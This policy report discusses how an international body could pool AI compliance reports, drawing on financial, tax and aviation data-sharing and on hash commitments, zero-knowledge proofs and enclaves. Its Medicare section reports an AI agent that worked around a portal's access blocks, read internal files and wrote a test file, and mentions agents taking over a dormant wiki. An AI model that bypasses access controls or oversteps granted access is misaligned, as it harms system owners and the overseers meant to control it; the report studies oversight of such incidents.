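Geelhoed and Hoving give both rates as settings a sender could choose. Suppose the receiver checks 50,000 of its own suspects, and 20 of them are on the sender's list. With a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, it gets about 70 matches, including the 20 real ones. With a rate of 1 in 7, it gets about 7,160. At the higher rate, a match proves almost nothing, which protects sensitive names but leaves the receiver with very little to act on.

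#### Guessing

A thief who steals a filter without the software learns nothing useful from it. Other members of the network have the software, so they are a greater danger. The mathematics does not stop a member from testing the filter for a politician or journalist who is not under investigation, and the sender would not find out. A member that knew a name but not a date of birth could try all of the roughly 29,000 dates in an 80-year span. At a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, about 30 dates would match, including the correct one.

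*Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records* (2014) reports that researchers broke a related system this way, using public lists of names and places and moderate computing effort to reconstruct the identities behind a large set of filters. Each filter described one person, so the attack does not directly apply to ma3tch, which mixes many people in one filter. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), a study for the Australian Bureau of Statistics, points out that a Bloom filter adds little protection once someone knows the secret key behind it.

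In 2013 two lawyers, Balboni and Macenaite, argued that data-protection duties do not apply to ma3tch because it compares anonymous profiles. Geelhoed and Hoving disagree, and their argument is stronger. The receiver of a match learns something new about an identifiable person and, if the filter covers only VAT fraud, also learns the suspected crime. Geelhoed and Hoving treat any filter that produces a match as personal data, although their team could not agree about filters that produce none.

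Europol, the EU's police agency, had hosted the FIU.net network since 2016. In December 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor decided that this broke the rules on whose data Europol may handle, because financial intelligence units also exchange information about people who are not formally suspects. In its *Opinion 5/2020 on the European Commission's action plan* (2020), the supervisor welcomed the Commission's search for a lawful way to manage the network, and the Commission took it over in 2021. A new version went live in February 2025, according to Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025).

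### Tax data and the Bulgarian breach

Tax authorities send one another far more sensitive information. Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks tell their local tax authority which customers live abroad for tax purposes, with their account balances and income. Once a year the authority passes these details to each customer's home country. More than 100 jurisdictions take part, and in 2023 they exchanged data on over 134 million accounts.

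The exchange seems to have changed where people keep their money. O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer (2019), in *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres*, associated it with an average fall of 22% in foreigners' deposits in such centres. They used the BIS banking statistics, so they were judging the effect of one pool of confidential data with totals from another. The fall does not prove that people paid the tax they owed, because some may have moved their money outside the exchange, which the United States, for example, has never joined.

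A country must pass a confidentiality review before it can receive data. The review is done by the Global Forum, a body based at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that monitors tax cooperation. It assesses whether the tax authority's data security meets international standards, and some countries have had to carry out an action plan before they could receive data. A country that isn't yet secure enough to receive data may still have to send its own. The Global Forum reviews security again after exchanges begin.

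These reviews did not prevent a serious breach. On 15 July 2019 Bulgaria's revenue agency discovered that hackers had got into about 3% of its databases. Bloomberg Tax's *Tax Data Exchanges With Bulgaria Remain Halted After Breach* reports that the breach affected 4 million living citizens and 1.1 million who had died. The stolen data, which someone passed to the media, included information other countries had sent under the Common Reporting Standard.

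The Global Forum suspended exchanges with Bulgaria as soon as it learned of the breach, and sent security experts there. Other countries would not have to resume sending data until Bulgaria had corrected the faults and a satisfactory review was complete, according to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019). Bulgaria improved its security and worked with its partners on notifying the people affected. It remains in the system. Bloomberg Tax's *Bulgaria Gazettes Decree Ratifying CARF MCAA, Addendum to MCAA-CRS* (2026) reports that Bulgaria ratified an update to the agreement in February 2026.

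The OECD stressed that the shared transmission system had remained secure, but the details of taxpayers in other countries had still leaked from a database in Sofia. Suspension kept new data out of a weak system but could not recover the data that had already leaked.

### Flight data that stayed with the airlines

Airliners record speed, height and many other measurements throughout a flight. US airlines use these recordings to find dangerous habits before they cause accidents, and also collect pilots' voluntary reports of mistakes. Comparing the data across airlines would reveal more, but the companies feared that sharing it would lead to penalties, lawsuits and bad publicity.

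In the mid-2000s NASA worked with airlines to build two distributed archives, one for flight recordings and one for pilots' reports. Each airline kept its data on a server at its own site. An analyst would send every server the same query, such as how often aircraft had approached a certain airport too fast. Each server computed its answer locally, and the analyst saw the combined result. All the servers had to use the same definition of "too fast" for the combined figure to be useful.

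In 2007 the FAA brought this work into a larger programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the non-profit MITRE operates. A board of government and industry members approves its studies, and the FAA may not use the airlines' data to punish them. An early study found a pattern of ground-proximity warnings around San Francisco Bay, which helped the FAA adjust how aircraft flew there.

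ASIAS appears to have changed its original architecture so that MITRE itself holds much of the airlines' data, stripped of identifying details. The main reason is probably that analysts wanted to match a flight's recording with radar tracks, weather and the crew's report, which is hard when each recording is behind a different company's firewall and the server answers only preset queries. Protection now depends less on where the data are stored and more on MITRE's independence and the agreements that bind it.

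The promises that persuaded airlines to take part also limited what regulators could do. In 2013 the US transportation department's inspector general found that FAA safety inspectors had only limited access to ASIAS. Pooled data can also show a danger that nobody acts on in time, as happened before an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators later found from FAA data and voluntary safety reports that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024.

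### Rules for an AI data pool

Members should agree on common formats before they send the first report. The derivatives repositories show the problems caused by agreeing on formats later, and FIU.net still has those problems more than 20 years after its creation. AMLA's *Final Report Draft Implementing Technical Standards* (2026), from the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, found that intelligence units often send each other attachments in different formats, some of them incomplete. It proposes shared templates with mandatory and optional fields. For AI, the most urgent need is a common reference number for each large training run, so that a run spread over two countries does not appear as two small ones.

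Access could follow the data hub's tiers, with detailed reports for a few named officials and totals for everyone else. But if a total covers only two companies, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. If the body publishes one total for five companies and another for four of them, anyone can work out the fifth company's figure. The body would therefore need to set a minimum number of contributors for each total and check each new table against those already published. Requiring every member's approval makes sense for a new use of the data, but requiring it for routine reports would let one government block them all.

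Limits on how data may be used need to be part of the system from the start. FCInet runs separate networks for tax and criminal investigations because the law often forbids investigators to use data from one for the other. AMLA's draft templates for FIU.net make broad consent the default, so the receiver can pass information to other competent authorities unless the sender gives a reason to restrict it. AMLA accepted that this was less secure than the opposite default but considered it faster. That is reasonable among EU police and financial authorities. Between the United States and China, data should by default stay with the team that received them, because either government would expect the other to pass them to its military.

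The ASIAS promise not to punish anyone would be too broad for compliance reports, because an AI authority has to act when it learns of a breach. The same promise could suit a separate pool of near-miss reports that developers submit voluntarily. That pool would need someone with a duty to look for patterns, and a deadline for responding to them.

An authority that suffers a breach should stop receiving data but should still have to report its own. Otherwise a government could escape oversight by being careless. The members should agree in advance who can order a suspension and what the authority has to fix before it ends. They should also plan for a breach at the international body. If national authorities keep the detailed records and the body deletes what it no longer needs, an intruder will be able to steal much less.

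## Deciding what an AI compliance report contains

An international body can pool only what national authorities send it, so its members have to agree on the fields of a standard report. They can take many of the fields from several laws and codes that already require AI developers to report.

### Reporting duties that already exist

The most detailed forms are European. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it fill in a *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model. Some items, such as the model's size, appear both as a figure and as a range, so a reader who needs only the range doesn't have to see the figure.

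Authorities receive the form only on request. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office requests items for its own work or on behalf of a national authority. Each request must give a legal basis and a purpose, and can cover only what is strictly necessary. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), developers also send the AI Office their risk-management framework, without redactions, within five business days of confirming it. Requests work well for evidence, but an authority cannot request a file on a model it has never heard of, so the international body would need to receive a few facts on a schedule.

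The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from the day a developer learns that its model played a part. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers must keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because traces of what led to an incident are scattered and easy to overwrite. The European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidelines that the AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", and doesn't require developers to report ordinary incidents.

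In the United States, reporting duties come from individual states. California's frontier law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois also has a frontier law, SB 315. An American national authority would have to merge what the states collect or replace it with a federal form. California's law allows for a replacement by letting the emergency services office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule.

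Under the Hiroshima reporting framework, an international scheme that the OECD already runs for the G7, companies voluntarily answer a questionnaire about how they assess risks, secure their models and govern themselves. The OECD publishes the answers, so an international body could receive all of them. But the answers describe a company's general practices, not whether a particular model passed a particular test, and the OECD does not verify them.

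A national authority could use the European form to pass on a coded name for the model, the quarter of its release and a rough figure for its training compute. It would withhold the architecture and the description of the training data. The plain description is the risky one of California's four items, because it might explain how an attack worked. The other three are already compliance metadata.

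All these schemes lack the most important field, the authority's own judgement of whether a model met the rule, because in each one a company reports to an authority or the public. The drafters would have to adapt aviation audits to cover that judgement and the record of unrepaired faults.

### One line per model

A quarterly report could have one line for each model and each rule. The version below takes figures given as ranges from the European form, corrective actions from aviation, short codes from nuclear accounting and hidden identities from Belfield's usage reports. No law or treaty yet uses all four.

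| Field | Example | What the reader can check | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer code | D-7K | Whether the same developer keeps failing tests | The developer's name, if the country has only one or two |
| Model identifier | Q4TX | Whether later reports and incident notices concern the same model | Nothing if random; the number of models if the identifiers run in order |
| Compute band | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | Whether the authority applied the rules for models of that size | The rough scale of the developer's spending |
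| Rule applied | Biological test, version 3 | Whether the authority used the current standard | What the model can do, if the rule covers only models with a certain ability |
| Result | Passed, failed or inconclusive | Whether any model went on sale after failing | After a failure, which developer has a dangerous model worth stealing |
| Who tested | Authority repeated the developer's test | How far the result depends on the developer's word | Which tests the authority cannot run for itself |
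| Date | Third quarter, before release | Whether testing came before release | The developer's release schedule, if the date is exact |
| Open corrective actions | One serious, 40 days overdue | Whether the authority gets faults fixed | That a weakness exists and is still open |
| Incident class | No harm, safeguards bypassed | Whether the report agrees with other countries' reports | An incident that the developer may not have announced |
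| Signature | The authority's digital signature | Whether the authority sent the report and nobody altered it | Little beyond the time of signing |

An innocent-looking model number can reveal a developer's output. Suppose a country has one developer, its authority numbers every model in order, and rivals see reports on models 4, 11 and 17. They can apply a formula that Allied statisticians used on the serial numbers of German tanks in the Second World War:

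Estimated total = highest number + (highest number ÷ how many numbers they have seen) − 1

Sequential model identifiers in a compliance report can reveal roughly how many models there are. If a report lists three identifiers and the highest is 17, the estimated total is 17 + 17/3 − 1, or about 22 models. Allied analysts applied this method to tank serial numbers and estimated German output for August 1942 at 327 tanks a month. Conventional intelligence had suggested 1,550, and German records later showed 342. Random identifiers prevent this kind of estimate and take almost no extra effort.

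If the report gives training compute in tenfold bands, rivals could probably guess a leading model's band from public information. At the current rate of doubling every six months, frontier models would take about 20 months to cross such a band, whereas a twofold band would let rivals follow a developer's growth every half-year. The bands' edges should match legal thresholds, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP and California's 10^26, so that readers can see whether the authority applied the right rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that American, British and EU oversight has relied on developers' own numbers, so the entry should also show whether anyone else has measured the figure.

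The form should have no comments box. An official who wants to explain a strange result will naturally describe the test, and the description could contain details that the other fields leave out.

Coded names can fail even in a country with several developers. If the country's report lists one new model for the third quarter, and only one developer launched a large model in those months, anyone who follows the news can work out who D-7K is and read that developer's earlier entries. The authority could issue new codes every year, but then the international body could not tell when the same developer had failed three years in a row. It is safer to assume that every reader knows who the developer is, and to leave out anything that would be dangerous to reveal about a named developer.

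### Why totals hide little in a small industry

Most readers would see only totals, as with the data on large banks, but a country's total may cover as few as three developers.

Suppose developer A used 50 units of training compute last year, B used 30 and C used 20. The authority publishes the total, 100. B subtracts its own 30 and learns that A and C used 70 between them. If B also knows from C's chip purchases that C used at least 15, it can work out that A used at most 55, close to the actual 50. A and C can do the same calculations about their rivals.

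The total reveals more about the largest developer when the third developer is small. Statistical offices often check how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contributor's figure by subtracting its own from the total. In this example, B's estimate for A is 70, which is 40% too high. If C had used 3 units instead of 20, the total would have been 83 and B's estimate 53, only 6% too high. An office that withholds totals when this error is below 10% would publish the total of 100 but withhold the total of 83.

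Comparing successive totals can reveal a new developer's figures. If developer D starts up the next year, the total rises from 100 to 112, and the other developers' use hasn't changed, then D used 12 units. Compute use rarely stays the same, but small counts often do. If a country has three models under investigation in spring and four in summer, just after D registered, most readers will conclude that the fourth is D's.

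California will soon face this difficulty because, from 2027, its emergency services office must produce an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, and very few companies train models large enough for the law to cover.

#### What random noise can and cannot hide

The amount of noise in differential privacy depends largely on a setting called ε (epsilon), which limits how much one contribution can change what an observer sees. With ε = 1, adding or removing a contribution changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero:

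Standard deviation of the noise = √2 × sensitivity ÷ ε

Sensitivity is the most that one contribution can change the true figure. In a count of incidents, where each contribution is one incident, the sensitivity is 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. That is less than 1% of a count of 200, too little to matter, but 70% of a count of two. When the true count is two, the published figure has a 37% chance of being wrong by more than one incident and about a 7% chance of being negative.

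Even this hides only a single incident. If a developer might have up to ten incidents a year, the authority has to set the sensitivity at 10 to hide the developer's whole contribution, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to 14. Repeated publication also weakens the protection. If the same incident counts towards four running totals, each with fresh noise at ε = 1, the combined guarantee is only ε = 4, so including the incident can change the probability of a given set of published totals by a factor of up to about 55.

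The method is useless for compute totals. A single developer can contribute 50 of the 100 units, so the sensitivity is at least 50 and the standard deviation is about 71. The published total could easily be 30 or 170 when the true total is 100.

A country with few developers should therefore not publish a compute total. Its authority could instead state that no model exceeded the agreed limit. Incident counts are safer to publish as a yearly worldwide total, which may be large enough that the noise doesn't matter.

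### Notices that cannot wait for the quarter to end

An organisation with an unfixed vulnerability in its server cannot wait for a quarterly report, and it needs technical details that a compliance report leaves out. Urgent notices therefore need a separate channel that sends the details directly to the people who have to act and only the metadata to the international body.

A firm has to send an early notice before anyone knows all the facts. The EU's form for major incidents at financial firms therefore marks which fields a firm must complete in the initial notification, the intermediate report and the final report (Official Journal of the European Union, *Data glossary and instructions for the reporting of major incidents*, 2025). A firm can also withdraw a false alarm by reclassifying a major incident as non-major.

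Notice of an incident should not have to pass through one office before reaching another. In Britain, an organisation that suffered a breach has had 72 hours to inform its regulator, which only then informed the National Cyber Security Centre. The UK government says in *Incident reporting* that this delays help, and has proposed a bill to change the deadlines and procedure.

Aviation offers a model for notices between countries. According to *Reportable Incidents*, the country where an aircraft accident happens must inform ICAO and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft as soon as possible. For AI, the first notice usually has to come from the developer's side, because the developer may be the only one who knows about the incident. A plane crash is obvious to the country where it happens, but the owner of a website may never notice that an agent has read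 its files.

The developer also needs to know whom to tell. Under *NIS 2 Chapter 4 Article 23*, part of the EU's cybersecurity directive, details of a serious incident that crosses borders go to a single point of contact in each country. An AI agreement could copy this and require someone to be on duty at all hours.

### The Medicare portal under a two-layer rule

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, and when the portal blocked access to some information, it found a way around the blocks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of government messages that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI told the Australian agency by email that the model had read parts of internal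 program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server.

If a two-layer rule had been in force, it might have given a developer 24 hours to report that its model had entered someone else's system without permission, starting when the developer first had good reason to believe this. The developer would have sent technical details to the affected country's contact point and, at the same time, a notice to its own national authority. That authority would then have had another 24 hours to pass the metadata to the international body.

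| Date in Australia | What happened | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | Nothing, because nobody had noticed |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident, after a review of billions of agent runs | By 13 August, OpenAI notifies Australia's contact point and the US authority |
| 14 August | OpenAI had told no one in Australia | The US authority sends the international body the incident class, the dates and the country affected; Australia confirms that it knows |
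| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | A progress report, if the incident is still open |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the weakness, informed Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline | Nothing new: at the same pace, the portal would have gone offline around 19 August |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident | Nothing new: the contact point would have told them in August |

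OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, and then at least 29 more to write to Services Australia. The rule could have eliminated nearly all of the 29 days but none of the 54. An incident notice therefore needs both the date of the incident and the date of discovery. Otherwise a developer that rarely looks for incidents could appear prompt because it reports them quickly once it finds them.

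The dates also need to be in the same time zone. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. The gap was 83 days if both dates are given in either country's time.

OpenAI attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That would be a fair reason to postpone a final report, but a first notice needs only the server's address, the time and a list of what is still uncertain. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman a week before the government received formal notice.

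Australia was slow as well. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours, because staff checked the inbox once a day. The inbox also attracted hoaxes, so a message about a rogue AI agent may not have stood out. A signed notice to a contact point with staff on duty would have been harder to miss. When a ministerial adviser asked on 19 September whether anyone had involved the AI Safety Institute, the agency's head of security replied that they had focused on the cyber incident.

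#### Classifying an incident that did little damage

Services Australia reasonably rated the impact as low, because it had no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. On a scale that measured only harm, the incident would not have been reported until the next quarterly report. But an agent that tries to get around a refusal is worrying whatever it gains access to. The incident class should grade harm and loss of control separately, and a high grade for either should trigger an urgent notice.

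Existing definitions would probably not have covered this case. California's law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The European deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches is more likely to apply, although a lawyer could argue that reading aggregate statistics and file names was not a serious breach.

Developers' own categories have the same gap. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI later said it had not disclosed this because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A second case of the same behaviour is useful to a regulator because it suggests that the first fix did not work, so similarity to an earlier incident should be a reason to report it.

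#### Private warnings and public disclosure

Six days after its email to Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. More complex cases have no fixed deadline. These include incidents that affect another organisation, according to Tom's Hardware, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of such incidents as soon as possible.

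The rule should set separate deadlines for warning the affected organisation and for publishing the incident. The organisation needs a private warning immediately, but publication can wait while a server is still vulnerable. Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. That is understandable during repairs, but it would also let an embarrassed government keep an incident quiet. Publication should follow the repair, with a final date that neither side can postpone alone.

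Australia now plans to make reporting compulsory. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that do not notify the government quickly. The government has not set the deadline, but Head Topics reports that companies that meet it can expect some protection from penalties. This protection makes sense when the victim might never discover the incident, because a developer that expects the same punishment whether or not it reports has good reason to keep quiet.

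An Australian law would not create the American half of the arrangement. The US authority in the example does not exist in that form, since developers have no general federal duty to report such incidents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI is working on proposals for how developers could report these incidents to the US government. According to Biometric Update, the 22 leaders who called for oversight of frontier AI in September also want governments to share reports of serious incidents. The United States did not sign that call.

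If both authorities had existed, the American report for the third quarter would have contained one line about the incident: the developer code, the model identifier, no known harm, safeguards bypassed, 54 days to discovery, one day to give notice, Australia informed. Australia's own report would have carried the same incident number. Neither report would have named the portal or described the weakness that let the agent in.

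## Proving a statement about data that stays at home

When a national authority reports that model Q4TX passed its biological test, the signature shows only that the authority made the claim. The authority could support the claim by sending the model, the questions and the answers, but the report is meant to keep those at home. With cryptography or special hardware, the authority can support the claim without sending them. These methods differ in the resources they require and in whom the international body still has to trust.

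### Fixing a record with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. If an authority sends the international body the hash of a test record today, it cannot substitute another record next year undetected, because the new record's hash would not match.

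A plain hash can still reveal a short record. If the record is a test score from 0.0% to 99.9%, in steps of 0.1, there are 1,000 possible scores. Anyone who knows the format can use a laptop to hash all 1,000 and find the one that matches the string the authority sent, in about a millisecond.

The authority can prevent this with a salt, a long random number that it attaches to the record before hashing:

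Commitment = hash(salt, record)

With a 32-byte salt, a guesser would have to try each of the 1,000 scores with each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible salts, which no computer can do. To open the commitment, the authority reveals the salt and the score, and the international body repeats the calculation. Every record needs its own salt, because otherwise two models with the same score would have the same commitment.

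Until the authority opens the commitment, the international body learns only that some record existed by a certain date. It has to trust only the hash function. But the authority could commit to two versions of a record and later open the more convenient one, so the rules should allow only one commitment per test and require that every member state receive the same copy of it.

#### One entry in a log of a million

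An authority can commit to its whole log of tests, incidents and repairs at once by building a hash tree, even if the log has about a million entries. It commits to each entry separately, hashes the commitments in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) takes 20 rounds. The authority sends only the 32-byte root abroad.

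Suppose the international body later asks about one entry. The authority shows it that entry, with its salt and its position in the log, and adds the 20 hashes that the entry's branch met on the way up:

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

The international body hashes the entry, combines the result with the first of the 20 hashes, hashes again, and repeats this with the remaining hashes. If the final result matches the root it already holds, the entry was in the log when the authority sent that root. The other million or so entries stay hidden. Because the authority sends the root before it learns which file the inspectors want to see, it cannot alter that file afterwards without being detected.

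Web browsers already rely on hash trees to check public logs of website certificates. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses the root of a hash tree to commit to the weights of an open AI model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can recompute the root.

### Proving that a hidden model passed a test

Opening a commitment reveals the record. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement about the record is true without opening it. Completeness means an honest prover with a true statement can convince the verifier. Soundness means a prover with a false statement will almost certainly fail. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Cryptographers prove this last property by showing that someone who lacks the record, but knows the verifier's random choices in advance, could fake a transcript that looks just like a real one, so a real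 transcript cannot reveal anything else about the record.

An example is the statement "the model behind commitment C correctly answered at most 20 of the 200 questions behind commitment D". The developer holds the weights and is the prover. An evaluator has written the questions and the answer key.

1. The developer publishes C, its commitment to the weights, and the evaluator publishes D, its commitment to the questions and the key. Neither can now swap its data unnoticed.
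2. The evaluator gives the developer the questions and the key. The developer runs the model on the questions, grades the answers and keeps every intermediate number.
3. The developer commits to all those numbers.
4. The verifier sends random challenges, and the developer answers each with a short calculation on the committed data. If any step of the run was wrong, some answer will almost certainly fail to fit.
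5. The verifier checks the answers against C, D and the limit of 20, and accepts or rejects the proof.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main tool in step 4, the sumcheck protocol. Most of a neural network's computation consists of sums of products. If the developer claims a total for 2²⁰ terms, about a million, the verifier can check it in 20 rounds without adding up the terms itself. In each round the developer sends a short polynomial and the verifier picks a random point on it, which halves the number of terms still in question. To defend a false total, the developer has to send a wrong polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at at most two points, and Sable picks each point from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so the wrong polynomial has almost no chance of passing.

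Some functions in a model are not sums of products. For these, the developer uses a fixed table of inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table.

The developer and the verifier do not need to be online at the same time, because the developer can derive the challenges by hashing everything it has committed to so far. This stops it from choosing convenient challenges. It can then attach the finished proof to a report, and anyone can check it years later. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the proof software, but not a chipmaker or a foreign official.

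To prove the result of a safety test, the developer has to run the model on the test questions. The developer therefore sees them, and the evaluator will need new ones for the next model. The proof can include grading if software can mark the answers, as with multiple-choice questions, but it cannot cover a biologist's opinion of an essay.

#### Proving times in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran et al., 2026) described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models, a judgement that was out of date within the year.

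In November Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model wrote a reply. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters (weights) but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, the unit of text that a model processes. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 chip proves about 110 tokens a second. The developer first spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads checks it in about 17 seconds. According to Anthropic figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens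 with the same model.

Sable appeared the same month. It proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. Each proof reveals some values from the calculation, so the system is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends the system for open models.

Proofs about training are less advanced. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that single steps of fine-tuning were carried out correctly, where fine-tuning means training a small addition to a finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves how well a trained model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses, however long the training took.

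| System | Model size | What it proves | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in large batches | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | One fine-tuning step | 122 to 249 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 13 billion | A check on 512 tokens | 41 to 131 seconds | Yes |

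The zkLLMPoT times are the least certain because they are sums of separate measurements of each operation, made on artificial data of the right dimensions. Projections are common in this field. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, measured complete blocks of small models and extrapolated to GPT-2, a model from 2019.

#### How far this is from a frontier test

A test of 200 short questions, with 1,000 tokens for each question and its answer together, comes to 200,000 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could prove them in half an hour. The proofs would take up about 3.8 GB, and the verifier would need about an hour to check them. This is practical today for a model like Llama 4 Maverick.

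But this would not prove the whole statement about C and D. FlashProve hides the weights, while the verifier needs to see the prompt and the reply, neither of which should leave the country in a biological test. Sable also proves that a known prompt produced a known reply, and neither system grades the answers. FlashProve is a better fit for the step between the developer and its national authority, which may see the questions and answers anyway. The authority could confirm that the committed model gave those answers without holding a copy of the weights.

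Frontier developers also test models on much longer tasks, in which the model uses tools and works for hours. FlashProve goes up to 1,024 tokens. Sable has reached 16,384, in 398 seconds, but the computation needed for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, grows with the square of the number of tokens. The leading closed models may also be much larger, and their developers mostly do not publish the sizes.

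Proving everything a popular model writes would be very expensive. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's overhead is 72 times ordinary GPU time, and 94 times at the heaviest load. With spot checks, if a developer had to prove only one reply in 1,000, chosen at random after it had sent them all, an overhead of 72 times would add about 7% to its computing bill.

According to Xia and colleagues, proving a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as much compute as the step itself. If a frontier training run took 100 days, proving every step at that rate would occupy the same chips for about 270 years. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that nobody has a technical way to verify training. The compute band in a compliance report is therefore one of the entries a proof cannot yet support.

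#### The integer copy and the code

Computers normally run AI models with rounded decimal numbers, and the result can change slightly with the order of the additions. A proof needs a calculation that always gives the same result, so FlashProve and Sable both convert the model to whole numbers. The converted model sometimes picks a different word than the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's integer model all the way through. Full matches can be rare even when the two versions usually agree. If they agree on 93% of tokens, and agreement on each token is independent of the others, fewer than one 100-token reply in 1,000 will match throughout.

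Sable's copy scores within 1.7 percentage points of the original on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. But if the copy is only just under a danger limit, the original might be over it. A developer could avoid this problem by releasing the integer copy, so that people use the same model the proof covers.

A verifier also needs to know exactly what a proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of a reply. It can cover every token, but Solberg points out that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply, so a developer could cut off the dangerous part of an answer. Sable also proves that the reply ended where the model's rules require.

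Software errors could undermine any of these systems. Proof systems do arithmetic with remainders, like a clock on which 13 o'clock and 1 o'clock look the same. In Sable, numbers wrap around at about 2.1 billion. If a sum in the model grew past that limit, a developer could substitute a wrong number with the same remainder, so Solberg shows for every step that the values stay small enough. FlashProve's developers used a proof assistant to check their protocol mathematically, but they do not guarantee that their paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. They also warn that the time taken to make a proof might leak information about the weights.

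### Running the test inside a protected chip

A secure enclave needs far less computation, and it can keep the questions secret from the developer. The chipmaker gives each suitable processor a secret key and issues a certificate for it. The enclave encrypts its memory, so the computer's owner should not be able to read it. Before sending the enclave any data, the developer and the evaluator use a procedure called remote attestation to find out what code it is running.

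The developer and the evaluator each send the chip a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The chip signs a message containing that number, a hash of the code it has loaded, and an encryption key for the session. Both sides check the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and compare the hash with that of the test program they agreed on. The developer then encrypts the weights for the enclave, the evaluator encrypts the questions, and the enclave runs the test and releases only the signed result. The machine can be in the developer's own country, in which case the evaluator sends the questions there and the weights don't leave the country.

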